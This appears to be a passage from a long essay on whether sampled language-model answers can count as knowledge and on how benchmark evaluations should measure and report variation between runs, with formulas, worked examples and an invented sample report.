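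The strict version of safety explains the difference quite well. The ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen differently, so the belief that it would lose could easily have been false. A misprint would require something to go wrong at the newspaper, which is arguably a more distant possibility. The version that requires truth only in most nearby worlds can't explain the difference, because the ticket loses in nearly all of them. Zhao (2020), in *How to Play the Lottery Safely*, rejects three attempts to solve the problem within a safety theory, including Pritchard's and Sosa's.

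A sampled answer is also the result of a random draw. Suppose models A and B from earlier were more accurate, so that A had a 99.9% success rate on each of 1,000 items, while B was always right on 999 and always wrong on one. Their average accuracy would be the same, but a different draw could have made any of A's correct answers wrong, whereas B's would still have been right. On the strict version of safety, only B's correct answers can be knowledge.

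A user seems to have little reason to care about this difference. Someone who asks either model one randomly chosen question has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a wrong answer, and the user of B can't tell whether the question was the one that B always gets wrong.

The difference matters more when B has many bad items. Vandenburgh retells a case by Goldman in which a man drives through an area full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns. He happens to look at one of the few real barns and correctly takes it for a barn. His eyesight is good, but he would have been wrong about almost any other building there. If B is always wrong on 40% of items, a user who asks about one of the other items is in a similar position, however often B would repeat its answer. Whether the answer is safe depends on whether asking a different question counts as using the same method, so the generality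 problem also affects safety.

Strict safety is also too demanding. When a model samples from its full vocabulary, every token has some chance of appearing, so no answer is entirely safe. The same difficulty arises for people. *Inductive knowledge and lotteries* argues that safety theories cannot easily exclude beliefs about lotteries without excluding ordinary knowledge based on experience. In Sosa's example, someone who drops a bag down a rubbish chute knows that it will soon be in the basement, even though bags occasionally get stuck.

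Vandenburgh suggests counting a possibility as nearby if its probability is above some threshold. This makes safety measurable, but the result depends on how the possibilities are grouped. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over ten different answers. With a threshold of 5%, no single wrong answer counts as nearby, but the ten together do, and the total error rate is what matters to a user.

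### What a user can know from one answer

A user can gain knowledge from a source that has none. According to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. People can learn the temperature from a thermometer even though it has no beliefs. So even someone who thinks language models can't know anything has to ask when users gain knowledge from their answers.

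Vandenburgh argues that an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and that high accuracy does not ensure this. He compares some uses of machine learning to the Blue Bus case, in which a company operates 80% of a city's buses and a bus of unknown ownership causes a crash. This makes it likely that the company was responsible, but it would be wrong to hold it liable on that basis alone.

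A user who believes a model's answer only because the model scores 95% on a benchmark may be relying on evidence like that in the Blue Bus case, since the score describes other questions. But the model's answer is a response to this particular question, whereas the company's share of buses has no connection with the particular crash. A witness who is right 95% of the time is therefore often a better comparison. The Blue Bus case fits best when the model's accuracy comes from base rates. As Vandenburgh points out, if only 2% of patients have a disease, a model that almost never reports it will be highly accurate even if it can't detect the disease at all.

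Users can have better grounds for trusting an answer if they ask more than once. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over ten wrong answers, at 6% each. A user asks five times in separate conversations and believes the answer only if all five agree. All five agree in only about 1% of cases, but when they do, the shared answer is right more than 99.9% of the time. By a reliabilist standard, that user knows the answer, while someone who asked only once does not.

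If a model gives the same wrong answer every time it errs, five runs agree about 9% of the time, and the shared answer is right in only 12% of those cases. A user who sees five matching answers can't tell from the answers alone whether the model's errors are all the same.

### Does a sampled answer express a belief?

Knowledge is usually taken to require belief, and many people doubt that language models have any beliefs. Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, deal with this by stipulating that anything a model asserts as true in its output counts as a "belief".

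Their own example shows why this works badly for answers that vary. In April 2024, they asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, for the birth date of the singer Jon Micah Sumrall, which Wikipedia gives as 13 October 1980. The answers included 28 December 1977, 26 December 1979 and 24 May 1980. If each answer expressed a belief, the model had several incompatible beliefs about his birth date.

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, offer a better definition, on which a model believes a claim if its confidence in that claim is high compared with the alternatives. Belief then depends on the whole distribution of answers, so a single sampled answer may not express a belief. An answer that appears in 90% of runs probably does, but one that appears in 30% is more like a guess, especially if another answer is more common. Fierro and colleagues note that the philosopher Crispin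 Sartwell doesn't count guesses as beliefs, so on his view a lucky guess isn't knowledge, even without a condition that rules out luck.

They also show how much the answer depends on the definition of knowledge. They asked Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The model therefore did not know that platypuses are mammals under a definition that requires it to believe everything that follows from a fact and nothing that contradicts it. It did know this under a second definition, because it could give an acceptable step-by-step justification, and under a third, which requires only that the relevant consequences are probably right.

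Fierro and colleagues used greedy decoding, which gives the model's top answer whether the model's confidence in it is 40% or 99%. Sampling many answers to each question would have tested their definition of belief more directly.

They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists, whether current language models know things. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 31% saying no and 34% saying yes. Both groups were more open to the idea that such models could know things in theory. The survey is from 2024, and better models may have changed some minds, but disagreements about the definition of knowledge would remain.

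On some theories of knowledge, a model that answers a question correctly on every run still doesn't know the answer. Hila (2024), for example, argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that knowledge requires understanding the grounds for a belief, and that language models only pass on information whose grounds people have already established. On this view, a user who checks the grounds may still learn the answer.

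### Does agreement between answers rule out luck?

Jacomy and Borra argue that a model can know something if luck did not produce its answer, and that perfect consistency is enough to rule out luck. They asked seven models, some in more than one configuration, for the birth dates of 128 people with Wikipedia pages, using 32 wordings of the question for each person. They set the temperature at or near zero, so the answers varied because of the wording rather than sampling.

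In 2023, GPT-4, the best model tested, gave the right birth date in 54.4% of its answers. When all 32 wordings of the question produced the same date, that date was right 90.8% of the time. Current models would presumably do much better, but the pattern is still informative. Part of the difference between 54.4% and 90.8% arises because models were more consistent about famous people, whose birth dates are easier to learn.

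Consistency can't rule out luck. Falcon-7B, another model in the same experiment, gave perfectly consistent birthdays for 20 people, but only one was right. By Jacomy and Borra's standard, it knew that person's birthday. A reliabilist would disagree, because only 5% of its consistent answers were right. Like the stopped clock, a model that gave everyone the same birthday would be perfectly consistent and occasionally right.

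A more refined measure of consistency comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*. Their method samples several answers to a question and uses a language model to group those that mean the same thing. "Leeds" and "She grew up in Leeds" would belong to one group. If $q_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

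$$H = -\sum_c q_c \ln q_c$$

If nine answers out of ten have one meaning and the tenth has another, the entropy is $-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1)$, or 0.33. It is zero when all the answers agree and highest when they all differ in meaning. Calculating it from the exact wording would be misleading, because ten paraphrases of one answer would give $\ln 10$, or 2.30, the same as ten contradictory answers.

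| Ten sampled answers | Success rate | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100% | 0 |
| Nine correct, one wrong | 90% | 0.33 |
| Three correct, seven with the same wrong answer | 30% | 0.61 |
| Three correct, seven with different wrong answers | 30% | 1.97 |
| All with the same wrong answer | 0% | 0 |

The first and last rows have the same entropy, so the measure can't distinguish a fact from a consistent mistake. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and they state that it does not catch systematic errors. High entropy is a good reason to doubt a single answer, but low entropy is reassuring only if the model rarely makes consistent mistakes, which an evaluator has to establish using questions with known answers.

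### Facts that a model stores but rarely states

A model that answers a question correctly in 30% of runs may have stored the answer without being able to retrieve it reliably, much as someone who can't remember a name may recognise it at once in a list. A birth date is almost impossible to guess, so a model that gets one right in three runs out of ten must have stored something about it.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts of this kind in three small open-weight models. For each question, they collected correct and incorrect answers and measured how often a correct one ranked above an incorrect one. For example, a ranking that puts the only right answer above two of four wrong ones scores 50%. They ranked the answers by the probabilities the model gave them and, separately, by a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones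 using the model's internal activity.

The internal scores were on average 40% higher than the external ones. For some questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the incorrect ones, but the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. By the rule of three, its success rate on such a question is probably below 0.3%.

Whether this counts as knowledge depends on the theory of knowledge. A reliabilist who looks only at outputs would say that the model doesn't know the answer, because the process that produces its answers is unreliable on these questions. Someone who cares about what the model has stored could say that it knows the answer but can't express it. A sceptic could reply that the probe learned from labelled examples and may use information that the model never uses. Stored answers are no use to someone who asks once, but they could matter to a developer, since better training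 or prompting might get the model to give them.

If a model produced the correct answer on only one run in several thousand, the answer could be a stored fact that the model rarely outputs or a chance guess. To find out which, an evaluator could show the model the correct answer among several plausible wrong ones, in many orders, and see whether it keeps choosing the correct one.

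## How should an evaluation report variation between runs?

Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark of 100 items. The score could mean that the model would get about 60% on the same items again, or on other items of the same kind. These two claims have different margins of error, and running the benchmark more times may reduce the first margin without reducing the second.

To find both errors, suppose an evaluator draws $M$ items at random from a large pool and the model attempts each of them $N$ times. One attempt at an item with success rate $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$, so the average of $N$ attempts at it has a variance of $p(1-p)/N$. The items also differ in $p$, which adds $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ to the variance of the result on a randomly drawn item. Averaging over $M$ independent items divides the total by $M$:

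$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{N}\right)$$

The square root of this variance is the standard error. The formula follows from the law of total variance, a textbook result. Miller introduced it to language model evaluation in 2024, and in November 2026 Milletarì and Kundu gave a fuller treatment that also covers pass@k and pass^k.

More runs reduce only the second term. If the evaluator cares only about these items, the first term disappears, and enough runs can make the error arbitrarily small. The table shows the error under both versions for models A and B from earlier, with 100 items. A succeeds 60% of the time on every item, while B always passes 60% of the items and always fails the rest.

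| Standard error, in points | Runs per item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| For all items of this kind | 1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| For all items of this kind | 10 | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| For these 100 items only | 1 | 4.9 | 0 |
| For these 100 items only | 10 | 1.5 | 0 |

Repeating an old item reduces the uncertainty in model A's score as much as adding a new item does. Repetition doesn't reduce the uncertainty in model B's score, which comes only from which items the evaluator drew.

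An evaluator can estimate the standard error for all items of this kind without separating the two terms, by averaging the attempts at each item, taking the standard deviation of those $M$ averages and dividing by $\sqrt{M}$. A common mistake is to treat all $N \times M$ attempts as independent. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each and an average score of 48%. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but pooling the 400 attempts gave 2.5. With more runs per task, the pooled figure shrinks towards zero, even though the evaluator has seen only 20 tasks.

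### More runs or more items?

The choice depends on how the variance splits between the two terms, and two runs are enough to estimate that. If a model passes an item with probability $p$, two attempts at it disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, so half the share of items on which they disagree estimates $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$. Repeating a random sample of the items is enough. Suppose a model scores 60% on 500 items, and a second attempt at a random 100 of them gives a different result on 18. The variance between attempts is then about 0.09. The total variance for a single attempt is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which leaves about 0.15 for differences between items.

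Cost matters too. If a new item costs $c_{\text{item}}$ to write and check, and each attempt costs $c_{\text{run}}$, the number of runs that gives the smallest error for a fixed budget is

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{\mathrm{Var}(p)} \cdot \frac{c_{\text{item}}}{c_{\text{run}}}}$$

With the figures above, and items that cost $500 to write and $10 to attempt, the formula gives 5 or 6 runs per item. If thousands of suitable items already exist, adding items costs almost nothing and one run per item is best. The formula applies only to the average score. Estimating pass^5 requires at least five runs per item, whatever the items cost.

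Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get a steadier score. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its success rates on the questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) turns every rate above one half into 1 and every rate below one half into 0. This removes the variation between attempts but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, which extra runs can't reduce. In a second example, the rates are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, and greedy decoding also raises the average score from 67% to 75%, which is higher than users will get at the normal temperature.

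### Comparing two models

Most readers of a benchmark score want to know whether one model is better than another. If both models attempted the same items, the evaluator should compare their results item by item. The standard error of the mean difference is then $s_d/\sqrt{M}$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the per-item differences and $M$ is the number of items. Hard items tend to be hard for both models, so taking differences removes much of the variation between items.

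Suppose an old model passes 300 of 500 items and a new one passes 310, a lead of 2 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives the lead a standard error of 3.1 points. If the new model alone passed 35 items and the old one alone passed 25, comparing the models item by item lowers the standard error to 1.5 points, and the 95% interval for the lead runs from −1 to +5. If the models had disagreed on just 14 items, with 12 going to the new one, the lead would still be 2 points, but the interval would be 0.5 to 3.5. Readers can't distinguish these cases using only the two scores, which is a good reason to publish results for every item.

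Some of the disagreements come from sampling. Two runs of model A disagree on 48% of items, even though the model is unchanged. Averaging several attempts at each item before taking the difference reduces this noise.

The standard error of a paired comparison may cover only variation between attempts, or also variation between tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after training on business tasks. On 98 retail tasks, the average rose from 64.0% to 67.9%. They give standard errors of 4.1 and 4.2 points for the two averages but 0.8 for the gain. The 0.8 is about what variation between attempts alone would produce, so it applies to these 98 tasks, while the other two errors also cover variation between tasks. For retail tasks in general, the error on the gain is probably larger than 0.8, and it would be 5.9 if the two versions' results were unrelated. The training clearly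 helped on the 98 tasks, but the evidence that it helps with retail work in general is weaker than "3.9 ± 0.8" suggests.

### How many items does a 2-point difference need?

Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, Miller's formula for the number of items is

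$$M = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{N}\right)$$

Here $\omega^2$ measures how much the true gap between the models varies from item to item, and $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the two models' averages of $p(1-p)$. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%.

As an illustration, let both models' success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. Then $\omega^2$ is 1/12 and each $\sigma^2$ is 1/6. (Miller uses 1/9 for $\omega^2$ in this case and concludes that a 3-point difference needs 969 items. That value corresponds to a correlation of one third, and with 1/12 the answer is 727.) For a 2-point difference, the formula gives:

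| Runs per item | Items needed | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,200 | 8,200 |
| 4 | 3,300 | 13,100 |
| 10 | 2,300 | 22,900 |
| Unlimited | 1,600 | Unlimited |

Under these assumptions, a benchmark of 500 items can't reliably detect a 2-point difference in general ability, no matter how many times the evaluator runs it. The smallest difference it can detect 80% of the time is 8.1 points with one run and 3.6 points with unlimited runs. These figures will differ somewhat for real benchmarks, because success rates are rarely spread so evenly.

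A claim about those 500 items alone takes much less data to support. Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs on SWE-Bench-Verified. With that much variation, about nine runs of each model would detect a 2-point difference 80% of the time. One run of each model is not enough to support either claim of a 2-point improvement.

### Items that come in groups

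The formulas so far assume that items are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about the same text. If a model misunderstands the text, it may get all of them wrong. The standard error then has to take the groups, or clusters, into account:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i-\bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

where $s_i$ is the result on item $i$, $\bar{s}$ is the average over all items, and the inner sum covers the items in cluster $c$. When a model does unusually badly on a whole cluster, the deviations add up before the formula squares them, which makes the error larger.

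Correcting for clustering can change the standard error a lot. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points with clustering and 0.44 without. On MGSM, a set of 250 arithmetic problems translated into several languages, the figures were 1.62 and 0.86. On RACE-H, the correction was only 10%, so evaluators have to calculate it each time. Repeated attempts at an item also form a cluster, and pooling them as if they were independent is the same mistake as ignoring that DROP questions share passages.

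### Small benchmarks

A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. This relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. The approximation can produce absurd intervals when there are few items. The table compares the CLT interval with three alternatives for a benchmark of 20 items, with one attempt at each.

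| Method | 19 of 20 correct | 20 of 20 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 85% to 105% | 100% to 100% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 75% to 99.9% | 83% to 100% |
| Wilson | 76% to 99.1% | 84% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 76% to 98.8% | 84% to 99.9% |

The Wilson interval includes every success rate $\theta$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is calculated from $\theta$. The interval therefore never shrinks to a single point, even when the model gets every item right. The Bayesian interval starts from a uniform prior and, after $s$ successes on $n$ items, takes the middle 95% of a Beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $n-s+1$.

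Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on tens of thousands of simulated evaluations with known true accuracies. With 100 items, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time even with very few items, while the exact method's intervals were wider than necessary.

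The normal approximation's shortfall of 2.5 percentage points seems too small to be "fairly catastrophic", as Bowyer and colleagues call it. Pooling repeated attempts or ignoring clusters causes much larger errors. But a Wilson interval takes one line of code, so there is little reason not to use it for a small benchmark with one attempt per item.

The Bayesian approach is most useful for more complicated data. Bowyer and colleagues found that with few items, even the clustered standard error was too small, and only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster gave accurate intervals. Their methods can also give the probability that one model is better than another, which readers often want to know. The main simulations favour the Bayesian methods somewhat, because they draw the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the methods assume. In further tests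 with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than those based on the normal approximation.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, apply a uniform prior to each item separately. An item with $c$ successes in $N$ runs gets an estimated success rate of $(c+1)/(N+2)$, and the score is the average of these estimates. The method ranks models in the same order as their plain averages and adds an interval. It also handles more than two outcomes, so an evaluator can record refusals separately from wrong answers.

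However, the interval applies only to the items tested, and a uniform prior suits some models badly. With 10 runs on 100 items, model B's estimated pass rate would be 11/12 on the items it always passes and 1/12 on those it always fails. Its score would be 58.3%, with an interval of 56.8% to 59.8%, which excludes its true score of 60%. Hariri and colleagues also show how to convert their standard deviation into one for the plain average. An interval centred on that average would include 60%.

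Detecting a small difference between models on a small benchmark can take many runs. In one simulation, two imaginary models had true averages of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. The method ranked them correctly 84% of the time with 80 runs and about 95% of the time with 199. For 11 real models on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, even 80 runs weren't always enough to determine the order.

Hariri and colleagues suggest declaring no winner when two models' confidence intervals overlap. This rule is simple but stricter than necessary. If both scores have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are 3.9 standard errors apart, but a difference of 2.8 standard errors is significant at the 5% level. For their own rankings, they use the better method of testing the difference directly.

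### What to put in the report

No formula can correct for information that a report leaves out. The following table is an invented report on an agent that handles refunds.

| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Version of 2 September 2026, temperature 1, limit of 200,000 tokens, and the same tools and prompt that customers get |
| Items | 200 refund requests, a random sample of last year's, each from a different customer |
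| Runs | 5 per item, a number chosen in advance |
| Which runs count | All five; server errors count as failures |
| Earlier attempts | 6 prompts, compared on 40 other requests |
| Score of each run | 69.0%, 70.5%, 72.0%, 73.0%, 74.5% |
| Average (pass@1) | 71.8%, with a standard error of 0.9 points for these items and 2.6 for refund requests in general |
| Items passed 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 times | 104, 26, 18, 14, 12 and 26 |
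| pass^5 | 52%, with a standard error of 3.5 points |
| Grader | A program compares databases and a language model checks the final message; grading 100 attempts a second time changed 2 verdicts |

The line on which runs count prevents a common exaggeration. Someone who reported only the best run could truthfully say that the agent scored 74.5%, 2.7 points above its average. The line on earlier attempts also helps prevent exaggeration, because choosing the best of six prompts on the test items would also have inflated the score.

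The counts of items passed 0 to 5 times are probably the most useful line, and they take up almost no space. A shop that needs three successes in a row can use them to work out that pass^3 is 58%. They also show that the agent never succeeded on 26 requests, which a developer might want to look at first. Raising the average score to the fifth power would have given a pass^5 of 19% instead of 52%, because that calculation assumes every request is equally hard.

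An evaluation should use the same model version and settings that customers get. Otherwise, even an accurate report may mislead them. Briefly describing the grader helps readers judge whether small differences could come from grading.

*Jais 3*, the report on Arabic-centred models mentioned earlier, follows several of these practices. Its appendices cover decoding settings, scoring and the variation between the three runs of each benchmark. The developers also had three language models check the benchmarks, and removed the 5.3% of items that all three flagged as flawed. One removed item gave the number of NATO members as 15 instead of 32, so a model with up-to-date knowledge would have failed it on every run. The developers released the removed items, which lets others check the decision.

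Three runs still give only a rough estimate of the variation. If scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the one calculated from three runs. Combining the estimates from many similar benchmarks makes them more precise, as does using the item-by-item results instead of three totals.

### Official guidance and current practice

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two relevant documents in 2026. The first is *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It responds to evaluations that rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different measures of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty properly, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*. It analyses 22 models on three well-known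 benchmarks, according to Future Ethics' *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*.

Keller and colleagues recommend generalised linear mixed models. In their simplest form, these treat the log-odds of success as the sum of a number for the model's ability and a number for the item's easiness:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{ability} + \text{easiness}$$

Fitting this to many models at once estimates each item's difficulty as well as breaking down the variance. This makes it easier to spot items that strong models fail and weak ones pass, which may have wrong answer keys. However, the simple form also assumes that the same items are hard for all models, which may not be true of models with different training. A more flexible form needs more data.

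In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on a draft that covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University describes the draft's practices as voluntary and offers NIST its research on the reliability of agents.

Agent evaluations need guidance most, because agents' attempts are long, expensive and variable. But NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, excludes both agent evaluations and the interpretation of results. For agents, it refers readers to the NIST draft, a METR protocol and the work of Rabanser and colleagues.

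Evaluators often fall short of even the voluntary guidance. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, observes that they often treat language models as if they always gave the same output. Miller notes that Meta's Llama 3 report was an early exception because it gave confidence intervals, but that those for reading tests were probably too narrow because they ignored clusters. Recent benchmarks do better in some respects. Li and colleagues published how many of their 507 business tasks each model passed on all 20 attempts, and Epoch AI kept its official score on the Erdős problems separate from the results of later attempts.

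### Is it worth the cost?

The cost of an evaluation rises in proportion to the number of runs. This hardly matters for short questions, but one pass through the 68 Erdős problems could cost up to $20,400 per model at Epoch AI's limit of $300 per attempt. Requiring ten runs for every evaluation would make many such benchmarks too expensive for everyone except large companies, and would probably lead to benchmarks with fewer items.

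Most of what a good report needs is much cheaper than that. Stating the settings, the model version and the number of runs, and publishing the result on each item, requires no extra runs. Running a random fifth of the items a second time adds 20% to the cost of the evaluation and shows roughly how much of the variation comes from sampling. In the earlier example, 18 disagreements out of 100 imply that the score on all 500 items would vary by about 1.3 points from run to run. Hariri and colleagues suggest adding runs only until the interval is narrow enough. This also saves money, provided that the evaluator sets the target width beforehand and doesn't stop just because the favoured model is ahead.

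One run per item is enough when the claim is about an average and the effect is large compared with the standard error. For example, a single run in each scaffold would have shown Devstral-2's drop of almost 29 points. One run per item also gives a precise average when there are several thousand independent items. But one run per item is not enough to support a claim about a small difference on a small benchmark, and it can't measure pass^k.

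An evaluator who can do only one run can make it more useful by publishing the result for each item and the exact settings. Anyone who later tests the same model under those settings can then compare their run with the first.
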